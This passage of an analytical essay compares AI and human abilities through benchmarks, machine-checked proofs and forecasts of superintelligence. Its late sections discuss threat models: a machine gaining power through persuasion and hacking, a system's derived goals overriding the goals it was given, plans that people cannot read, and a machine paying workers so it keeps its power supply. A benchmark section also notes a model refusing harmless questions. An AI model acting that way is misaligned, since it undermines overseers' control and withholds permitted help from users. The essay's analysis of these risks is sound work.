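A computer can check a proof like this step by step if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and ran it through three independent checkers, all of which accepted it. Passing these checks doesn't show that the theorem is the one mathematicians care about, so the group also expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces.

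They also tested the proof by deleting the condition that M is closed. The proof failed, as it should, because without that condition every operator has an invariant subspace. For any nonzero vector x, the linear combinations of x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself and that is never the whole of H.

Here Claude is being compared with every person who had worked on the problem. In 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville separately posted papers claiming the opposite answer, and Claude's operator contradicts both.

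Claude contributed to two other famous results in late 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude's task was to put a known argument into a form that a computer could check, which involved proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community project to do the same. Then in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released millions of lines of Lean code to verify the proof, which is more than 250,000 pages long according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved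 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

On these problems, AI has surpassed what a whole profession could do over decades, which is the strictest human standard. But the results don't show how good Claude is at an average research problem, because companies announce the famous problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail on. Alpöge is also an expert, so the Riemann proof shows what a person and a machine can do together.

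### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Most research has no proof checker, and researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the model read the results and chose the next experiment. All contestants used the same coding agent, so their own programming skill made little difference. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within five days.

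The human contestants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same coding agent and the same limits, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

The score measures efficiency. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. In October 2026 Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average. Each attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the experts, but it's unclear by how much. The interval is wide mainly because models' scores often varied by a factor of ten or more between problems. A model can therefore be well ahead on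 average and still be less efficient than the experts on some problems.

The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest first reran the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. The models also benefited from a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, this drop could be chance, and the experts might have slowed down too, since they never tried the harder version.

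Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a completely new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. About 72% of them combined published methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a published method.

All the contestants worked on problems that someone else had chosen, and the evidence on choosing problems is less favourable to machines. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. In November 2026 they reported that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

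*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs and treating the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Human researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so a test like this can show that a model's judgement is worse than theirs but not that it is better. *TasteVal* avoids this problem because it scores what the experiments achieve.

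Machines are thus much better at some of the skills we call "research" than at others. Whether they have surpassed people at research depends on how finely we divide the work, as with Ana's French and Welsh contracts in the first section.

### Easy questions and the cost of a mistake

Most tests of AI use hard questions, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, then wrote close variants of each, changing details such as names or layout but not the reasoning. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

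Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times, which makes 16 answers in a row. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

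C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% by the usual method. By the stricter method it scores 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so one unreliable question pulls down the whole family.

The table gives some of the results from November 2026, in percent. The last two columns also use the strict standard.

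| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | Maths and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5 was the best model at choosing experiments but came twelfth of 18 here. This is partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions, though those refusals lowered its score by only about four points on the strict standard.

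The results also show that models get some questions wrong every time and others only some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it made nearly all its mistakes on the same few questions, which it repeatedly got wrong. Other models were more erratic. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

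The human results don't show that people beat machines at simple things. Four people answered the original question in each family once, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and got 90.8% right. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single answers, even though Kelly's team had kept only questions that at least three of the four people answered correctly. Nobody tested whether a person could answer 16 in a row correctly. Someone who made random mistakes at the average human rate would manage it about 21% of the time, though a careful person might do much better.

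The models tended to do worse on the kinds of question people found easier. Kelly's team compared people's results on the full set of 315 candidate questions with models' results on the 136 that survived. Because the two sets differ, only the order of the categories is comparable, not the scores. People did worst on maths and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on maths and rule-following (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64. For example, the models nearly always solved logical deduction problems, where people made the most mistakes. Three of four people also missed or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

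Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because another AI model classified the errors, but a second model from a different company classified 72% as visual.

More thinking time helped much less with vision than with tasks that could be worked out in words. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This suggests that the models often fail to see what is in the picture, and that reasoning can't recover what they missed.

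In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model fell back on something familiar, either accepting a false premise or giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. A person who had never heard the original riddle couldn't make that mistake. Experience usually improves performance, but here it seems to worsen it, as when a driver turns towards the office out of habit on a day off.

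### Which gaps have closed?

These tests compare AI systems with people ranging from members of the public to specialists, so the scores in the table shouldn't be put on one scale.

| Task | People | Model | When the model's result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI experiments (efficiency) | 1 | 2.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) | October 2026 |
| Easy questions, one answer | 90.8% | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | November 2026 |
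| Judging safety research proposals | 77% | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | August 2026 |

The gap in choosing experiments closed fastest. GPT-4 (2023) scored 0.03 for efficiency, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (2024), scored 0.07, which means an expert could match o1's final result with about 7% of the chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best efficiency score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Models have recently become much quicker at reaching good results, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

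AI systems also seem to have caught up with people on trick questions in everyday language. SimpleBench has more than 200 such questions about social situations, space and time, and nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on them. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but it has crossed the statement out without saying when. The 1.8-point difference meant little anyway, because only nine people took the test.

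Vision has also improved from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision families in the Google test, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable went from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. The remaining weakness therefore doesn't look permanent, though nobody has shown that it will disappear.

People still outscore AI in the most recent dated comparison of expert knowledge. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. On 12 February 2026 the best model's score was 48.4%, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields. That was ten months ago, so the gap has probably narrowed. The human figure also combines the best person for each subject, and no single specialist would get anywhere near 90% on the whole exam. The best model may already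 have had a higher total score than a typical physicist or historian would get.

All these tests use text or pictures on a screen, so none of them shows whether a machine could knead dough or comfort a frightened child.

### How can scores rise together and leave gaps?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 models on four groups of questions: maths and rule-following, reasoning and language, spatial problems, and vision. The models' strict scores were strongly correlated between every pair of groups, from 0.77 for maths and reasoning to 0.98 for spatial problems and vision. A single composite score accounts for about 90% of the differences between the models across the four groups.

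This resembles the general factor in human test scores, but it may arise because newer and larger models usually have more training data and computing power, which both improve many skills at once. The 18 models also include cheap, fast ones that do badly at everything. The correlation between maths and reasoning is 0.77 across all 18 models but only 0.27 among the nine best. Some of that drop is due to range restriction, as in the hiring studies, and some may be noise, because there are only 18 families of reasoning questions.

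The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the index very closely predicted their own scores for how efficiently models choose experiments (an R² of 0.95), provided the fit allowed the relationship to change in December 2025. Before then, efficiency doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. So even when a general score has tracked a particular skill well for years, the amount of improvement in that skill that comes with each extra point can change.

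A common factor describes how models differ from one another. It doesn't show how any of them compares with people. Suppose a model's score on each task depends only on its general capability, g:

score = a + b × g

The constants a and b differ between tasks, but every pair of tasks has a correlation of exactly 1 across models, so the common factor is as strong as possible. If people score h on a task, a model beats them only when g is above (h − a) ÷ b, and that threshold can differ greatly between tasks. The table uses invented numbers.

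| Task | Model's score | People | Model with g = 30 | Model with g = 60 | Model with g = 90 | Model beats people when g is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 10 + g | 60 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Negotiating a price | 20 + 0.4g | 50 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 75 |
| Counting objects in photos | 0.8g | 90 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 112.5 |

The model with g = 90 beats the other two models at everything and beats people by 40 points at algebra, but it is 18 points behind people at counting. The correlations alone don't show this gap.

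A common factor could still lead to superiority in every domain. In the same example, if g keeps rising and every b stays above zero, the model will eventually pass people on all three tasks. Gaps last only if g stops rising or some skill stops improving with g, perhaps because the model can't get the experience that skill requires.

Real skills can also diverge more than this. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on maths and rule-following, 93.3% to 86.6%, but lost on vision, 47.9% to 71.4%. The correlation of 0.87 between the two groups makes such reversals less common, but they still happen.

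### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, rather than a "familiar intelligence" that works as a human mind does. Even within one domain, it may show great insight and then make an error that hardly any person would make. AI systems have different architectures and goals from ours and don't share our evolutionary history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason why the things that are easy for us should also be easy for AI.

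They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems". These far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. She puts chatbots in this class because they are much broader than a chess program but have gaps that a normal adult doesn't. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the idea of a "savant" problematic, partly because of a long history of stereotyping.)

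Schneider's argument implies that machines could become superhuman in one domain after another without ever passing through a human-like stage. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. To reach that stage, a chatbot would have to improve where it is weak and get worse where it is strong, and developers have little reason to make it worse. Many people imagine that machines will become like us before they become better than us, and those who are waiting for a human-like machine as a warning may never get one.

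Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence has a single level, for the same reason that they reject any single score for many abilities. They compare the usual picture, which assumes a single level, to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the top must pass the three-quarter mark, though not by the same path. On this picture, a machine that went from below human level to above it would have to match people overall at some point, even if its mix of abilities looked nothing like ours.

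Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into one absurd mistake. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice and make an image-recognition program misidentify it completely. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite these experiments in reply to critics who conclude from such mistakes that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof that we lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to successes, since a machine's proof about Hilbert spaces is no evidence that it can count mugs.

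The Google results support much of this account. Nearly opposite things were difficult for people and for models, and models from different companies often made the same mistakes. In one family of spatial questions with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

But an AI can have a strange profile of abilities and still be better than a human in every domain. Suppose a person scores 76 for maths and 84 for vision, and a machine scores 99 and 90. The person is stronger in vision than in maths, and the machine is the reverse, but the machine scores higher in both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as their architectures differ. The differences they describe make it likely that machines will catch up with people at different times in different domains, but don't show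 that there are domains where machines will never catch up.

Their objection to a single scale also becomes weaker as the gap between two minds grows. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with physical strength. It may be impossible to say whether the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. But Tyson is clearly stronger than the writer's grandmother, since he would win nearly any contest of strength we could devise. If a machine beat people at every task on a list, it would rank first however we weighted those tasks.

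### What can these systems tell us about a human-like machine?

Wang's hypothetical machine has mechanisms like ours but different experience. Current language models have different mechanisms too, and they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. When a model fails at something people find easy, we can't tell from the failure alone whether it lacked the right experience or the right mechanisms.

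Current models provide good evidence about how experience affects skill. They are strongest in mathematics and programming, where written records and automatic checks are plentiful, and they have become far better at choosing experiments with clear scores. This fits Wang's claim that a system's abilities depend heavily on its experience. It also fits the reply that machines can get much more experience than people, and that a gap caused by too little experience may close within a year or two.

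The models' weakness in vision fits Wang's explanation less neatly. Wang says that sensors, actuators and experience usually explain why a machine falls short, but Kelly's team gave the models complete, uncropped image files, and pictures to learn from are plentiful. The cause may lie in how the models process images, or in priors. Evolution gave people a visual system that was already good at separating objects before anyone learned to count, whereas engineers developed most of the methods behind language models to process text. If priors explain the gap, a machine that shared our mechanisms for seeing might not have this weakness, but it might also lose some of the models' advantages, such as the ability to keep track of a proof thousands of pages long.

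## What should forecasters expect once machines reach human level?

Forecasts of superhuman AI usually estimate when machines will match people and how long they will then take to far surpass them. The length of that interval depends on what "human level" means. If it means better than people at every task, machines will already be superhuman at everything when the interval begins.

### What surveys ask about the interval

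*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted responded. In the survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that this would be feasible by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

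AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that human-level machines will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers from 282 people were 10% and 60%, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

A machine that meets the first definition already beats people at every task, so these answers are about the step from better to vastly better. In the question, "vastly better" also included "vastly cheaper". A machine could therefore meet the second definition by becoming cheaper, without becoming more skilled.

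*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. It used a lower bar for human level, which meant doing most professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence meant greatly surpassing every person in most professions. The median estimates of the chance of getting from the first to the second were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. This transition is closer to the one in question here, but "most professions" allows plenty of exceptions. Neither survey asked how long a human-level machine would take to overtake people in every domain.

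The answers also depend heavily on phrasing. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. One possibility they raise is that these researchers had just thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made the whole goal seem further away.

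The researchers may have misjudged which tasks would take machines longest to master. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). They also expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, but to need 27 to solve a famous mathematical problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the problems on that list, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, only three years after the survey.

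A more recent panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a more precise definition. An AGI must outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition excludes nursing and plumbing, and allows the machine to do worse than those professionals at up to a tenth of these tasks in every office job.

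The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%. Multiplying their two medians gives about 40%. The survey didn't ask about an interval after AGI.

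*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI. On nearer-term questions, they have often been too cautious. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

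The people who expect AGI soonest are not necessarily the best guides. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Some forecasters describe the step from human level to superintelligence in much more detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the best-known scenario, published in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

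AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides this into four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of the best researcher's job.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researchers.
4. An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

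The first three milestones all concern AI research. The fourth also requires ability in law, medicine, diplomacy and everything else. The scenario resembles the second version of Chalmers's argument, in which one ability improves itself and the others improve only if they depend on it.

The AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It tracks coding and "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It then converts these into general abilities, a step the project calls "very rough". The new model also changes the final milestone from "every cognitive task" to "virtually all cognitive tasks". In the model's calculations, this means being able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States far better than the best people, after three months of preparation with the resources of a large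 technology company. A machine could meet this standard and still be very bad at other tasks, such as baking.

The revised model also makes a rapid takeoff less likely. Let the speed-up be how many times faster AI research goes because of AI. In the original model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes b times as long as the last, ten doublings take

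3 × (1 − b¹⁰) ÷ (1 − b)

months. That is about 10 months when b is 0.7, but 78 months, or six and a half years, when b is 1.2. A growing supply of chips would shorten the second figure, and in 38% of the new model's simulations the doublings still get faster. But a modest change in one uncertain number can turn months into years.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance within three years. He said the model doesn't represent data shortages separately, and guessed that including them would make its forecast for automated coding later. If Reed is right that most work leaves little data to practise on, such shortages would matter even more after coding is automated, when machines have to move from AI research to everything else.

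The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median dates for automated coding earlier again, Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In a later update, the project estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. It also lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs, because an improvement to a model's software often has no effect until someone trains a new model with it. These revisions mostly concern coding, so they provide little evidence about the step from AI research to other domains.

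### The slowest domain sets the date

Machines won't be superior in every domain until they surpass people in the last one. Suppose machines have an 80% chance of surpassing the best people in each of five domains by 2040. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of surpassing people in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If machines will surpass people either in all five domains or in none, the chance is 80%. That is the maximum, because succeeding in all five requires succeeding in each one. The chance could be lower than 33% if success in one domain made failure in another more likely, for example if companies moved engineers from robotics to software.

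Progress across the domains is probably somewhat correlated. Suppose overall AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each domain has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. The average for each domain is still 80%, but the chance for all five is 77% if progress is fast, 12% if it is slow, and about 44% overall. The table shows how the result changes with the number of domains.

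| Number of domains | Independent | Fast or slow progress affects all | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 80% |

Independence between domains also spreads out the dates when machines overtake people. Suppose machines are equally likely to overtake people in a given domain at any time in the next 20 years, so the median wait for each domain is ten years. With five independent domains, the median wait is about 2.6 years for the first domain to be overtaken and 17.4 years for the last. Nearly 15 years of uneven abilities would then be normal, even though none of the five domains is harder than the others.

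We can't tell from correlations between benchmark scores which column of the table to use. As the algebra and counting example showed, scores can rise together even when machines pass people at very different times. Any two quantities that rise over the years will also correlate, even unrelated ones such as a child's height and the price of bread.

Forecasting errors would be better evidence. Forecasters could predict when machines will overtake humans in each of 20 domains, and later check whether their errors were correlated. If machines overtook translators, surgeons and negotiators all much earlier than expected, progress in those domains probably has a common cause. If the errors were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities for each domain would give roughly the right joint probability.

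Forecasters would also benefit from knowing what limits progress in each domain. If robot surgery and robot plumbing both need better robot hands, one invention could speed up both, while a law against machine judges would delay automation only in the courts.

Until someone collects such evidence, forecasters have to assume a correlation. In 17% of simulations in the AI Futures Project's December model, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the last, by at least as much as in the original scenario. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, partly because the project assumed that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He suggests a late start could lead to a faster takeoff, because companies would have built up far more computing power by then.

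### One threshold or many domains?

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are also based on someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced colleague might be much faster.

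Horizons can be very different in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and software, doubling every two to six months. In a preliminary version of the comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the results show why forecasters need to know both the current level in each domain and the rate of improvement.

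For example, a domain with a horizon 100 times shorter than the others needs about 6.6 doublings to reach their current level. That will take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, but more than six and a half years at one doubling a year, and the other domains will have advanced further by then.

The choice of domain can make the method misleading. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports an example from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If researchers had measured time horizons in chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, even though they couldn't have done ten minutes of ordinary office work.

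A date for one general threshold is easy to communicate, but when two people both say 2035, one may be thinking of a typical office worker and the other of the best person in every profession. A forecast for a single domain has to name the task, the people machines are compared with and the measure, so anyone can check it later. However, the forecaster may treat every domain separately and overlook an advance that improves them all, such as a much better way for models to learn on the job.

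Forecasters can deal with both problems by giving a date for each domain and a separate probability for a general advance that would bring all the dates forward. They should probably expect machines to surpass people first in domains where software can check the work within minutes. The last will likely be domains that need a skilled body, results that take years, or permission that people refuse to give. But the survey answers about mathematics are a reason not to be too confident about this order.

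### Power without superiority in every domain

A machine can become powerful before it outperforms people in the domain where it improves most slowly. Dogs have a better sense of smell than people, hawks have sharper eyes and chimpanzees are stronger, but people largely decide where all three can live. People got that power from a few important abilities, such as planning, language and passing on knowledge. They can also use other animals' abilities, as when a police officer trains a dog to follow a scent.

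Chollet complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion see intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

A machine could similarly get around its weaknesses. It could pay a plumber to fix a leaking pipe, or run a program to count objects in photographs. This is one reason why Bengio's short list of strategy, persuasion and hacking is a better guide to danger than a count of the domains where machines are ahead.

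The comparison with animals has limits, because people build AI systems and can design them to be switched off, whereas animals never had such control over people. Power also depends on money, equipment, legal authority and the ability to communicate, which a machine wouldn't automatically have just because it was skilled.

People's remaining strengths could also give them some power if machines depended on those strengths. For example, if only human technicians could keep power stations running, they could threaten to stop work. The threat would be effective only if nearly all of them agreed, because a machine could keep its electricity by persuading or paying enough of them to continue. Being better than machines at poetry would give people less influence, because machines wouldn't depend on it.

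### Would people still understand and control such machines?

Wang thinks people could stay in control of a human-level machine even after its total score had risen far above ours. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* argues that the designers would still understand how it worked, because they had specified its mechanisms for learning and reasoning. Its behaviour would therefore remain "understandable and predictable in principle". Building such a machine would also mean that people understood intelligence, which would help them make the machine serve human values.

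Understanding a mechanism doesn't always make its behaviour predictable. The programmers of a strong chess engine can read every line of its code, but they can't say which move it will play without running it or a program like it. They can predict that it will beat them, but that prediction would be no comfort if a machine were competing with people for something more important than a chess game. Wang and his co-authors accept that the design of NARS isn't enough to predict its behaviour either.

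NARS can also develop goals its users never gave it, because it derives new goals from its beliefs about how to achieve the ones it was given. It treats each derived goal as independent of the original, so the new goal can grow stronger and even suppress the old one. For example, a machine with the goal of keeping a warehouse tidy might conclude that deliveries make a mess, adopt the goal of preventing deliveries, and keep pursuing it after the warehouse has run out of stock. Wang and his co-authors say this independence is at the core of creativity, but acknowledge that it makes it harder to ensure that the system acts in people's interests.

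Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet suggests another difficulty, which is that people might read a machine's plan and not see what it would do. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A patient teacher could have explained the physics to them, so the example fits Wang's claim that people could understand the machine in principle. But that may help little if the machine acts before anyone has learned the physics, or has a reason not to teach it.

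Wang's claim is also limited to machines whose mechanisms people designed. Engineers choose the structure of a language model and the way it learns, but training sets its billions of parameters, and nobody fully understands the mechanisms that result. When Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, only 20% gave this better than even odds. On another question, 69% thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

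Wang doesn't expect today's mainstream methods to lead to AGI, so he could say that these answers concern the wrong kind of machine. But if those methods do lead to AGI, his reason for expecting people to stay in control won't apply to the AGI that companies build.

A design like NARS would still have advantages because it stores its goals and beliefs as separate statements with numbers attached, so an engineer could look for a derived goal that was growing too strong. This would help as long as the engineer could find that goal among millions of others and stop the machine in time. Neither condition depends on whether the machine is worse than people at some tasks.

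### What would people's remaining strengths be worth?

Some people hope that human workers will always have a place because machines won't be best at everything. Economists have a stronger version of this argument, which works even if machines are better at every job. It relies on the difference between absolute and comparative advantage. A worker has an absolute advantage over someone else at a job if they can do more of it in an hour, and a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it.

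Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 60 contracts or, by teaching several pupils at once, give 6 piano lessons. In the same hour, Ana can check 2 contracts or give 1 lesson.

| | Contracts per hour | Lessons per hour | Contracts given up per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The machine has an absolute advantage at both jobs, but Ana has a comparative advantage at teaching. Both she and the machine's owner gain if she gives a lesson for the owner in return for having 5 contracts checked. In the time the lesson takes her, she could check only 2 contracts herself, and the owner saves enough machine time to check 10.

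This shows that a worse worker can still have something to trade, but not that she can earn enough to live on. If renting the machine costs $60 an hour, a lesson from it costs $10. If pupils don't care who teaches them, Ana can't charge more than $10 for an hour's work. If the owner builds more machines and the rent falls to $6, Ana can't charge more than $1, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. Her wage is safe only while machines are scarce, and companies can build machines much faster than people can raise and train workers.

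Something similar happened to farm horses when tractors spread. Horses could still do some work, but on many farms that work was no longer worth the cost of their food and care.

An absolute advantage may not protect wages either. If people remained better than machines only at comforting frightened children, millions who had lost other jobs might compete for that work, which could lower its pay. People who owned shares in the machines might still do well, but that income wouldn't depend on their skills.

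Being needed for a job also doesn't give someone control over important decisions. A hospital may have an irreplaceable surgeon and still not let her set its budget. People could pass laws that reserve some jobs and decisions for humans, as most countries now do with judges and juries. These laws would protect people even where machines were more skilled, but only as long as people could enforce them.
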